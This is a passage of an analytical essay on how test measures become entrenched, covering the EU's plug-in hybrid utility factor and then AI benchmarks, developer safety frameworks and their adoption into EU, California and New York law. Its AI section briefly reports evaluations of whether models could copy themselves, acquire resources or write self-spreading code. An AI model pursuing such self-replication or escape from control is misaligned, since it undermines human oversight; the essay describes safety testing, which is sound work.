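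This approach avoids some of the problems of a fixed test. Software cannot detect a safety case the way Volkswagen's software detected a driving cycle, and a manufacturer can add a new hazard to its argument without waiting for a committee vote. But safety cases are hard to compare, and a weak one can be long and persuasive. The manufacturer also chooses the claims and holds most of the evidence. In-service reporting is the main protection against a convincing but wrong argument. For this reason, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the "true test" would come from operational experience.

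Numerical measures will probably return anyway. An authority that must decide whether a car matches a competent human driver needs some way to measure both, and Waymo already has a method and more driverless miles than anyone else in the United States. China's representative told the forum's working party that her country's regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum has also been preparing a guidance document on how to interpret the new rules, and a common measure could become standard through that document without a vote to add it to the regulations.

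## 2014 to 2026: the assumed electric share of plug-in hybrids

California could drop its disengagement count fairly easily because no legal limit depended on it. The European Union is finding it harder to correct the electric share it assumes when rating plug-in hybrids. Officials can correct it by changing one constant in a formula, without new laboratory tests, but carmakers' fines and drivers' taxes depend on the result.

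A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs low. Technicians test the car on the WLTP laboratory cycle in both conditions and get two very different results. To combine them, they need to know how owners divide their driving between battery and engine, which no laboratory can measure. Regulators therefore assume a figure, the utility factor (UF). It is the share of a car's distance that the rules treat as driving mainly on the battery. The official carbon dioxide figure is then

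CO₂ = UF × (CO₂ on the battery) + (1 − UF) × (CO₂ on the engine).

### A curve drawn from petrol and diesel cars

*Development of a European Utility Factor Curve for OVC-HEVs for WLTP*, a technical report of November 2014 by Andreas Eder, Nico Schütze and three co-authors, explains how they derived the European version of this number. OVC-HEV is the regulators' abbreviation for a plug-in hybrid. Eder and Schütze worked at BMW, and their co-authors were a member of the Dutch vehicle authority and two consultants.

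Plug-in hybrids were still new to Europe, and no representative records of how people used them were available, so the calculation used records of about 1,400 conventional cars. Some came from the database that engineers had used to design the WLTP's speed schedule, and Fiat supplied the rest. Anyone who wanted to check the calculation had to ask Fiat for one database and Heinz Steven, one of the consultants, for the other.

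The idea was sensible, because if you know how far a petrol car goes each day, you can work out how much of that distance a battery would have covered. A battery with a range of 40 km would cover the whole distance for a driver who does 30 km a day, and a third of it for one who does 120 km.

Averaging the two drivers' personal shares, 100 and 33 percent, gives 67 percent. Dividing their combined electric kilometres, 70, by their combined total, 150, gives 47 percent. The second method is better for estimating pollution, because a kilometre on petrol pollutes just as much whoever drives it. The authors still chose the first because a few long-distance drivers in an unrepresentative sample could distort the second. They expected to switch once they had records from real plug-in hybrids.

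They also had to assume how often people would charge. They used one full charge a day, a figure from an American engineering standard, and acknowledged that nobody could yet tell what European customers would do. The electric share depends heavily on charging frequency. A car with a 60 km electric range that does 40 km a day can run entirely on its battery if the owner charges it every night, but if the owner charges it every third night, the battery covers only 60 of every 120 km.

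The last decision was how to combine the databases. Fiat's cars were small or mid-sized and had driven four times as far in total as the others, so they would have dominated a simple merger. The other database had more kinds of car, but only a few of some kinds, and some of its drivers averaged over 100 km a day. The authors gave each database half the weight. They compared the result with curves weighted by new registrations, annual mileage and type of car, and it agreed well with the last. Equal weighting gave more influence to the long-distance drivers, which probably lowered the assumed electric share, so it does not look like a favour to carmakers.

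In June 2014 an EU working meeting agreed to use the curve "until more representative data are available". A study of real customers was tentatively planned for about 2020.

### One constant, three official figures

For a car that can travel x km in battery mode, the formula is

UF = 1 − exp[−(c₁(x/d) + c₂(x/d)² + … + c₁₀(x/d)¹⁰)],

where d is 800 km and the ten coefficients run from c₁ = 26.25 and c₂ = −38.94 to c₁₀ = 7,154.94. It reproduces the authors' curve to within 0.1 percentage points, which is remarkable precision for a curve that depended on a guess about charging.

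For a range of 60 km, x/d is 0.075 and the terms in the inner brackets add up to 1.62. The utility factor is therefore 1 − e^(−1.62), or about 80 percent. Suppose the car emits 160 g/km on petrol and nothing on the battery. The table shows its official figure with the original constant and with the two the EU later chose to replace it.

| Constant d | Assumed share on the battery | Official CO₂ |
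|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 80% | 32 g/km |
| 2,200 km | 49% | 81 g/km |
| 4,260 km | 30% | 112 g/km |

The car and its laboratory results are the same in every row. A larger constant stretches the curve, so a car needs more range to be assigned the same electric share. With a constant of 2,200 km, it needs a range of 165 km to be assigned an 80 percent share, which used to require 60 km.

The difference is worth a lot of money to a carmaker. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous analyst, gives the EU's average limit for new cars as 93.6 g/km from 2025 to 2029, with small adjustments for each company. A company that exceeds its limit pays €95 per excess g/km for each new car it registers. A plug-in hybrid at 32 g/km lets its maker sell another car that emits 155 g/km and still comply on average. At 112 g/km, the same hybrid would make compliance harder.

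### What owners did

By 2021 researchers could compare the curve with data from real plug-in hybrids. In *Realistic Test Cycle Assessment of Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicles in Europe*, a summary published by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, Plötz fitted the formula to 1,385 private cars in Germany and 10,872 company cars in Germany and the Netherlands, adjusting only its constant. The best fit was 1,540 km for private cars and 4,200 km for company cars. For a car with a 60 km range, these constants give electric shares of 61 and 31 percent.

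Plötz offers three explanations: the earlier estimates had left out long-distance driving, owners charged less often than expected, and batteries did not take cars as far on the road as in the laboratory. Manufacturers had also supplied most of the information behind those estimates.

A single constant for all cars depends heavily on the mix of private and company owners. Plötz assumed an even split and got a constant of 2,460 km, which gives an electric share of 46 percent for a car with an electric range of 60 km.

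The next study, *Real-world usage of plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2022), by the ICCT and Fraunhofer, covered about 9,000 cars in the EU, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Private cars covered 45 to 49 percent of their distance with the engine off, and company cars only 11 to 15 percent. The official procedure assumed that about 70 to 85 percent of driving was in battery mode. Company drivers probably have less reason to charge when their employer pays for petrol. On the road, private cars emitted 90 to 105 g/km of CO2 and company cars 175 to 195, compared with official averages of 37 to 39.

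Meters in new cars were expected to produce much better data, but not for several years. The ICCT argued that regulators could replace the 800 km figure with 4,260 km without waiting for that data.

### A correction in two steps

According to *Making PHEVs count*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, the European Commission's first plan for these rules would have left much of the gap in place until the late 2020s or 2030. The group welcomed a later draft as an improvement, but calculated that official figures would still be 25 g/km too low until 2027.

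The final version, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023), set the constant at 2,200 km from January 2025 and at 4,260 km, the ICCT's figure, from January 2027. Each step applied to newly approved models first and to all new cars a year later. The ten coefficients changed only by rounding. A maker could declare that an already approved model met the new rules without retesting it.

This made the change far cheaper than replacing a driving cycle. The 2014 curve was reasonable when no representative data existed, so the early errors fit what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence. The later years look more like an avoidable loss, because a better constant was available by 2021 and adopting it would have added little administrative cost. Carmakers would have borne most of the other costs.

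The European Commission also gave itself until the end of 2024 to revise the 4,260 km figure, where appropriate, using data from the meters. In February 2026 the planned figure was still 4,260 km.

### What the meters recorded

In plug-in hybrids, the fuel meters that the EU has required since 2021 also record how far the car travels in each mode, how much of that distance it covers with the engine off, and how much electricity it takes from the grid. *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 981,139 cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

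These cars used an average of 5.9 litres of fuel per 100 km, compared with an official 1.5. They covered 42 percent of their distance in battery mode and 31 percent with the engine off. Weighting every kilometre equally, instead of every car, lowers those figures to 39 and 27 percent. The averaging method that Eder and colleagues worried about made a difference of three or four percentage points, much less than the errors in the assumptions about charging, range and long trips.

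Plötz and colleagues then calculated how far fuel use on the road would exceed the official figure with different constants:

| Constant d | Average excess on the road |
|---|---|
| 800 km | Over 300% |
| 2,200 km | About 100% |
| 4,260 km | About 40% |
| About 7,200 km | About 20% |

The goal is 20 percent because that is roughly the excess for ordinary petrol and diesel cars. At 7,200 km, a car with a 60 km range would have a utility factor of only 19 percent.

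The meters recorded a much higher share of driving in battery mode because of how the test defines that mode. Technicians repeat the driving cycle until the battery's net energy loss over one cycle falls below 4 percent of the energy needed to drive that cycle. Everything before that point counts as battery mode, even if the engine supplies much of the power. On the road, the cars used 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 km in this mode, nearly twice the laboratory value. The Škoda Superb covered about 75 percent of its distance in battery mode but only about 36 percent with the engine off.

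The best constant therefore depends on what the utility factor is for. The law defines it as the share of driving in battery mode, and the best fit for that is about 3,190 km. This lies between the 2025 and 2027 values, so a carmaker could fairly argue that 4,260 km understates the share. For distance with the engine off, the best fit is about 4,730 km. Only the much larger constant brings official fuel consumption close to reality, because it also compensates for engines that run in battery mode. Regulators could fix that problem separately, but as long as the formula has only one adjustable number, they have to understate the electric share to get a more accurate CO₂ figure.

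The records are imperfect. They indicate that 11,307 Porsches had each driven an average of 27,000 km and taken an average of 7 kWh from the grid over that whole distance, less than most of them would need for one full charge. Yet these cars had covered 23 percent of their distance with the engine off. Either their engines had been recharging the batteries or the meters had failed to record much of the charging. Porsches are about 1 percent of the sample, so they hardly affect the averages.

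All three studies also share a lead author, Patrick Plötz, and the constant now in EU law came from the second. The third study's sample is much harder to suspect of being merely convenient, because it uses the official records of nearly a million cars. Plötz and colleagues write that their electric shares are within about one percentage point of the Commission's own results for 2021 cars.

### Four, five or six times

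People who quote the size of the gap do not always say who calculated it. Plötz and colleagues cite the European Environment Agency, the EU body that publishes the meter records, for an official range of three to five times, and their own averages come to about four times. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated both the fivefold figure in its *Smoke screen* and the sixfold figure it published in September 2026.

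*Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reports that 220,000 cars averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km officially, a sixfold gap. The gap was fourfold for the cars that Plötz and colleagues studied, which emitted roughly 140 g/km on the road and 35 g/km officially. Most of the increase therefore comes from a lower official figure, probably because newer cars have longer ranges and the 2014 curve assumed a generous electric share for them. Emissions on the road hardly changed, so the official improvement did almost nothing for the climate.

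### The case for a freeze

The industry began campaigning against the 2027 step while the 2025 one was still taking effect. In September 2025 Matthias Zink, president of the parts makers' association CLEPA, called for a freeze, according to InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*. That December, Energy Connects' *EU Mulls Five-Year Respite From Combustion Ban for Hybrids* reported that the Commission was about to defer the stricter calculation. Czechia was still asking for the deferral in February 2026 and warned that carmakers would stop investing in plug-in hybrids if the cars lost their low-emission status, according to comments circulated among governments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IX (Automotive)* (2026).

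In a March 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, Källenius and Zink (2026) asked the Commission, on behalf of Europe's carmakers and parts makers, to keep the 2025 value. The letter is the fullest statement of the industry's case.

They argue that companies have invested billions of euros that will take years to earn back, and that these companies need predictable rules while revenue is falling and jobs are being lost. This is a fair reason not to surprise an industry, but the 4,260 km figure had been in the law since early 2023, so keeping to the timetable would also have been predictable. A late freeze is hardest on companies that had prepared for the change.

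Källenius and Zink also point out that cars are improving. The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids reached 78.4 km in 2024, about 10 km more than a year earlier, and some recent models exceed 100 km. But the formula already accounts for longer range. Even with the 2027 constant, raising the range of the 160 g car from 60 to 100 km would cut its official figure from 112 to 89 g. A more serious problem with the argument is that when Plötz and colleagues limited their analysis to long-range cars, every method gave a larger constant, meaning those cars fell even further short of the curve.

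The letter's argument about charging is better supported. Electric shares range from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia, and the authors attribute the difference to the price and availability of public charging. They would rather governments improve charging than penalise the cars. It seems unfair to blame carmakers for drivers who never plug in, since carmakers can't set electricity prices, but the official figure is meant to estimate emissions, whoever is to blame.

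Charging more often would also have a limited effect. In the records that Plötz and colleagues studied, the average fuel use of frequently charged cars did not fall below about 2.8 litres per 100 km, or 64 g of CO₂ per km, because their engines kept starting in battery mode. Toyota and Renault cars did considerably better than average in this mode, so engineering matters as well as owners' habits.

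Källenius and Zink also complain, correctly, that the 2027 constant would exclude most plug-in hybrids from the EU's low-emission class, which some subsidies and other benefits depend on. A car qualifies if its official figure is no more than 50 g/km. To meet that limit, the 160 g car needed a range of about 40 km under the 2014 curve, needs about 110 km with the 2025 constant, and would need about 212 km with the 2027 one. The 2025 value already excludes many plug-in hybrids, however, and legislators could change the 50 g threshold instead of keeping an inaccurate estimate of emissions.

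The German carmakers' association, the VDA, has suggested two other ways to raise the electric share: cars could show drivers how much of their distance is electric, or require them to charge at least every 500 km. Plötz and colleagues estimate that the display would save at most 7 g/km and compulsory charging another 2 to 3 g/km. These savings would help, but they are small compared with the gap of more than 100 g/km.

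The same researchers modelled what would happen if the EU permanently cancelled the 2027 step. In their model, which is based on Germany's official projections, carmakers could meet their targets until 2030 with fewer electric cars and more petrol ones. This would add about 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2045. A temporary freeze for some plug-in hybrids should add less.

### The proposal of 28 November 2026

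In June 2026 the Commission said it would introduce the stricter constant on 29 November, about a month earlier than the 2023 regulation had required. On 28 November it proposed a freeze instead. Cars with an electric range of at least 80 km would keep the 2025 value until 1 January 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report. The freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November. From 2030 the Commission would regularly update the utility factor using records of real driving.

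The Commission described the freeze as "temporary short-term flexibility" that would give manufacturers time to improve their cars and an incentive to build longer-range ones. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that it also wanted "continuity and consistency" in the calculations and less paperwork. The VDA welcomed the proposal, saying it would help parts makers in particular. Transport & Environment had argued against cancelling the update. For longer-range cars, the new timetable is close to the one the group had criticised in the Commission's first draft.

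The 80 km condition is not very demanding, because the average new plug-in hybrid almost met it in 2024. It also creates a sharp step in the official figure. With the constants in the proposal, the 160 g car would be rated at about 100 g/km if its range were 79 km and about 66 g/km if it were 80 km, whether or not the owner ever charged it. A maker whose model falls just short now has a strong reason to fit a slightly larger battery.

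The freeze itself lowers the figure for an 80 km car by about 33 g, from the 99 g that the 2027 constant would have given it. If such cars made up a tenth of a company's sales, its fleet average would be 3.3 g lower. A company that would otherwise miss its target would then save about €310 in fines per new car, or €310 million for a million cars.

The proposal would amend both the current Euro 6 rules and the newer Euro 7 rules, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). The Commission is consulting national representatives through its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which is due to vote on 8 December 2026, according to LeRaffl. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. If they accept the proposal, regular updates based on real driving will begin about ten years after the customer study that Eder and colleagues had tentatively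 scheduled.

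## 2018 to 2024: AI developers' own tests become common measures

Meters in plug-in hybrids eventually gave European officials a record of real driving to check their formula against. AI developers had plentiful records of use much earlier. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023. Yet academics and developers used hardly any of those records to build the measures that spread through the industry, relying instead on exam questions, programming exercises and tasks written by experts. Some of these measures are public benchmarks, which developers use to compare and advertise their models. Others began as tests that a few companies devised to decide whether a new model was too dangerous to release.

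### How a benchmark is built and scored

A benchmark combines a set of problems with a rule for turning a model's answers into a number. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues add that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as a shared basis for comparison. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. A later version, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options, which lowers the score from guessing to little more than 10 percent.

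Programming tests need another rule, because a model may write a different program each time. OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, runs each program against prepared checks and reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If a model writes n programs for an exercise and c of them work, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that writes ten programs, two of which work, has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@5 of 78 percent.

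The number of problems in a benchmark also affects how precise its scores are. AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark in developers' announcements that year, consists of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking easy. But each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model with a 90 percent chance of solving each one would often score 5 points too high or too low by luck. Developers can average several runs, but the score still depends on which 30 problems the competition set.

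### How a test becomes the default

Researchers shared test data before the current AI industry existed. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that in the early 1960s several American laboratories had programs for reading handwriting, and each laboratory had tested its own. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4 percent accurate, scored 19.6 percent on the new cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman mailed them for little more than the cost of reproduction. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a formal standard should be better designed. Researchers adopted it anyway because it was available and let them compare results.

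Orr and Kang describe a similar process in modern research. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model succeeds, and anyone who wants to claim a better model must report results on the same data. Later researchers copy the choice, and the dataset's many citations start to look like evidence of its quality.

OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, to show what its code-writing model Codex could do. OpenAI published the test with Codex in July 2021. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the exercises at the first attempt, while the company's earlier GPT-3 solved none. Google, Meta and Anthropic later reported HumanEval scores for their own models.

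This looks like the QWERTY story, but lock-in should be weaker for AI benchmarks. A typist learns one keyboard and a carmaker designs its engines around one exhaust test, whereas an AI developer can report twenty benchmarks at once. Adding another usually takes little extra work, and the developer can keep the old test for comparison while trying a new one.

### How concentrated benchmarks are

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and image tasks. Eriksson and colleagues cite the survey's finding that only a small minority of benchmarks become widely used. Fifty-one percent of the benchmarks had results from at least three different dates. In language research, the most popular 10 percent of datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined;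 for images, the top 5 percent did. The survey probably understates the share of neglected tests, because it covers only benchmarks with at least one reported result.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same public catalogue, Papers With Code, to see who had created the popular datasets. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. To measure concentration within each research task, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of times researchers used each of n datasets, and x̄ is the average, then

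G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they use only one of many. For American incomes it is about 0.41. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, and concentration had risen since 2015. In language research, which led to today's chatbots, any rise was smaller, and researchers created more of their own datasets.

Both studies end before ChatGPT's release. The main source for more recent benchmarks is *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, by Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025). They took 248 language-model benchmarks from a public registry in June 2025. They gave a Google model the title and year of the paper that introduced each benchmark, asked for each author's institution and country, and counted the benchmarks by country. The United States, China and the United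 Kingdom produced 83 percent, and the Gini coefficient was 0.889.

For comparison, the Gini coefficient would be 0.88 if three of 25 countries each wrote a third of all benchmarks and the other 22 wrote none. The coefficient measures where the authors worked. It counts every benchmark equally, however widely used, and doesn't adjust for a country's size. The registry lists only openly available tests and favours English-language projects, so some of the concentration may come from what it leaves out.

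Cebrian and colleagues also tried to measure influence by combining each benchmark's citations with its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub and dividing the credit among the authors' institutions. This produced a separate Gini of 0.89, with one institution holding 31 percent of all influence. These figures are harder to trust because they conflict with others in the same paper. A table gives the baseline Gini as 0.675. The concentration index, which is the sum of every institution's squared share, is reported as 0.042, but a 31 percent share alone would contribute 0.096.

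Some newer evidence, however, suggests that few tests become common measures. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and maps had used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular made up only 10.6 percent of evaluations. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were each highlighted by only one developer. AIME 2025 appeared in nearly half of the announcements that cited any benchmark, but the tenth most common test appeared in only a quarter.

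A few tests get much of the attention, most get hardly any, and the leading ones change quickly. HumanEval was not among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025. MMLU ranked tenth overall and 35th among closed models, which outsiders can't download. Nearly 72 percent of the benchmarks in use had come out within the previous three years. The LA-4 driving schedule, by contrast, has lasted more than fifty years.

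The style of test has lasted longer than the individual tests. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU, MMMLU is a translation of it, and AIME 2025 replaced AIME 2024. Most leading benchmarks still consist of questions with one correct answer, often in mathematics. Replacing easy questions with harder ones of the same kind is a little like tightening an exhaust limit without changing the driving cycle used to test cars.

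Developers have also become more involved in writing the tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, more than half of them published in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks in the study addressed safety. However, the study left out model cards, where developers usually put safety results, so it is evidence only of what they advertise.

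Benchmark scores also did not necessarily decide whether a product was released, and developers needed other tests to make that decision. *More than Marketing?* (2024) quotes one practitioner who had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

### From model cards to system cards

In late 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document called a model card. It would list the model's intended uses, describe the data, and report performance separately for different groups of people and conditions, so that a buyer could see where the model would fail even if its average score was good. One example was a card for a program that detects smiles, with error rates broken down by age and gender.

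Many developers adopted the name, but they disclosed less as competition grew. According to Cebrian and colleagues, by 2024 developers did not disclose even the size of about two-fifths of new models, and reporting on training time and hardware had declined since 2020.

OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, shows how the document had changed. OpenAI called it a system card because it covered the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. The company withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, citing competition and safety, but it described a dozen kinds of risk, including false statements, discrimination, privacy, economic effects and overreliance. It also reported tests by more than 50 outside experts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money or computing power. ARC found the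 early versions it tested ineffective at this, but it could not train them further for the task.

The card was more informative about dangerous abilities than a traditional model card. However, OpenAI chose the tests and wrote the account after it had decided to release the model. No published rule set out which result would have stopped the release.

### The frameworks of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached the abilities of the next level, Anthropic promised to have that level's protections in place before going further, and to pause if it could not.

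The tests made this promise measurable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported on a short list of tasks meant to warn of dangerous autonomy. One task was to write a simple program that would spread itself to vulnerable computers. A model would reach the warning threshold if it succeeded in at least 10 percent of attempts on at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose the ability to be tested, the conditions, the mix of tasks and the threshold, which are the same four choices as in the phone battery example.

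OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind published its own Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and that October Anthropic rewrote its policy. By then the three companies had thresholds for similar dangers:

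| Risk | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Anthropic, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Chemical weapons | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Cyber attack | Threshold | Threshold | Under study, no threshold |
| Autonomy or automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion | Threshold | None | None |
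| Discrimination, privacy, overreliance | None | None | None |

### Where the list of risks came from

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had 26 authors from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI. It gave equal space to cyber attacks, physical attacks (for instance with drones) and political manipulation.

Chemical weapons gained attention in 2022, when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, changed its drug-discovery software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours the software generated 40,000 such molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Anthropic did much to extend the concern from specialised programs like this one to language models, and to biology. It spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts, and in July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the US Senate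 that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack.

ARC, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked at OpenAI, contributed the most to tests of autonomy. Its evaluation team, which later became a separate organisation called METR, also helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic credited the team for this.

The companies' similar lists drew on shared work. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which named nine dangerous abilities. The companies' frameworks included weapons, cyber attack, self-copying and AI development in some form. Neither political strategy nor deception became a category with its own threshold in any of the three frameworks.

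In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had described a much broader set of 21 language model risks in six groups, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, environmental damage and harm from people trusting a chatbot too much. Companies continued to discuss many of these risks in system cards and usage rules, but under the frameworks no score on them could stop a release.

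One reason is that the frameworks were about catastrophes. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's definition was similar. A company that might have to halt a product has good reason to reserve that step for the worst outcomes. Ease of measurement probably mattered too. A developer can give a model a hacking exercise before release and count its successes, but it can't easily observe a year of growing dependence on a chatbot in a laboratory. Public safety benchmarks have a similar bias. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of these benchmarks, finds that the most visible ones cluster around "historically tractable or canonical risks".

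In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, leaving it to other company rules, and replaced autonomy with the narrower category of AI self-improvement. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Companies can change these frameworks without a committee vote, so they can correct a bad choice quickly, but they can also drop a category because it is inconvenient. Both companies have tracked biological weapons and cyber attack throughout.

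### Laboratory results and records of use

Nearly everything these tests counted came from a laboratory. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. The study was a much better experiment than asking the model exam questions because it measured what people could do with the model's help, though it did not record what customers had tried to do.

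Developers used some customer data in other ways. For GPT-4, OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false and used them to train the model to make fewer such errors. It did not make release conditional on how often those errors occurred.

There are good reasons for this. A model has no record of use before its release, and a developer hopes never to have a record of a biological attack. Chat logs are also private. These reasons are weaker for common harms, where an earlier model's record could help predict what its successor will do. In 2023 only the developers had such records at scale, as Google had for self-driving cars in 2014, but California required Google to report some of what its cars did on the road.

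One test shows how a measure could move from a company's safety work into general use. In 2023 researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults that programmers had reported in public software projects. OpenAI wanted to use it in the autonomy category of its Preparedness Framework, but some of the tasks were unfair or impossible. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check the tasks and in August 2024, working with the original researchers, released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By 2025 this version was the seventh most popular benchmark in AI developers' announcements, where they presented a high score as a selling point. In early 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a harder successor.

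### The case for letting developers begin

Developers can fairly say that nobody else could have started the testing. Only they had the models before release. They also had most of the computing power and many of the specialists. A study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Running a test could also be expensive, and OpenAI may have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high score. The British government did not set up its AI Safety Institute, the first public body of its kind, until November 2023, two months after Anthropic's policy. Waiting for an official test would have meant releasing several generations of models without one. Some tests also have to be kept secret, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is itself dangerous.

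Developers' access to unreleased models is a strong reason for them to run the first tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what to test, because choosing which harms matter doesn't require that access. Outsiders could also test a model extensively once it was available. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University published HELM, which compared 30 language models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and, where possible, reported bias, toxicity and robustness as well as accuracy for each task. Developers therefore had a public example of a broader scorecard a year before the first frameworks, but they did not make it a condition of release.

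## 2024 to 2026: developers' measures enter law and official guidance

Until 2025 no law required an AI developer to have a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs voluntarily, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents with thresholds for severe risks. In the second half of 2025, the European Union, California and New York required the largest developers to have one. Their rules specify in some detail which documents a developer must produce, but give it much more freedom to decide what its tests measure.

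### From promise to duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months and took comments from roughly a thousand participants, including the developers. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

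California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

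| Risk | Developers' frameworks | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Usually a threshold | Always assessed | Covered |
| Cyber attack | Threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Always assessed | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Partly, as autonomy or automated AI research | Always assessed | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI until April 2025, Google DeepMind from September 2025 | Always assessed | Not covered |
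| Discrimination and privacy | No threshold | Considered among possible further risks | Not covered |

California's list is close to the companies' own, but its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the one in Anthropic's policy was. An incident qualifies if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU code differs more from company practice, because a signatory cannot drop manipulation from its list the way OpenAI did.

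The documents carried over almost intact. The framework kept its name and most of its contents, and the system card became California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report. The EU report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can see details that a company might not publish. That could matter because public reports are uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting checklist called STREAM. All three reports had gaps, although they were among the most detailed available.

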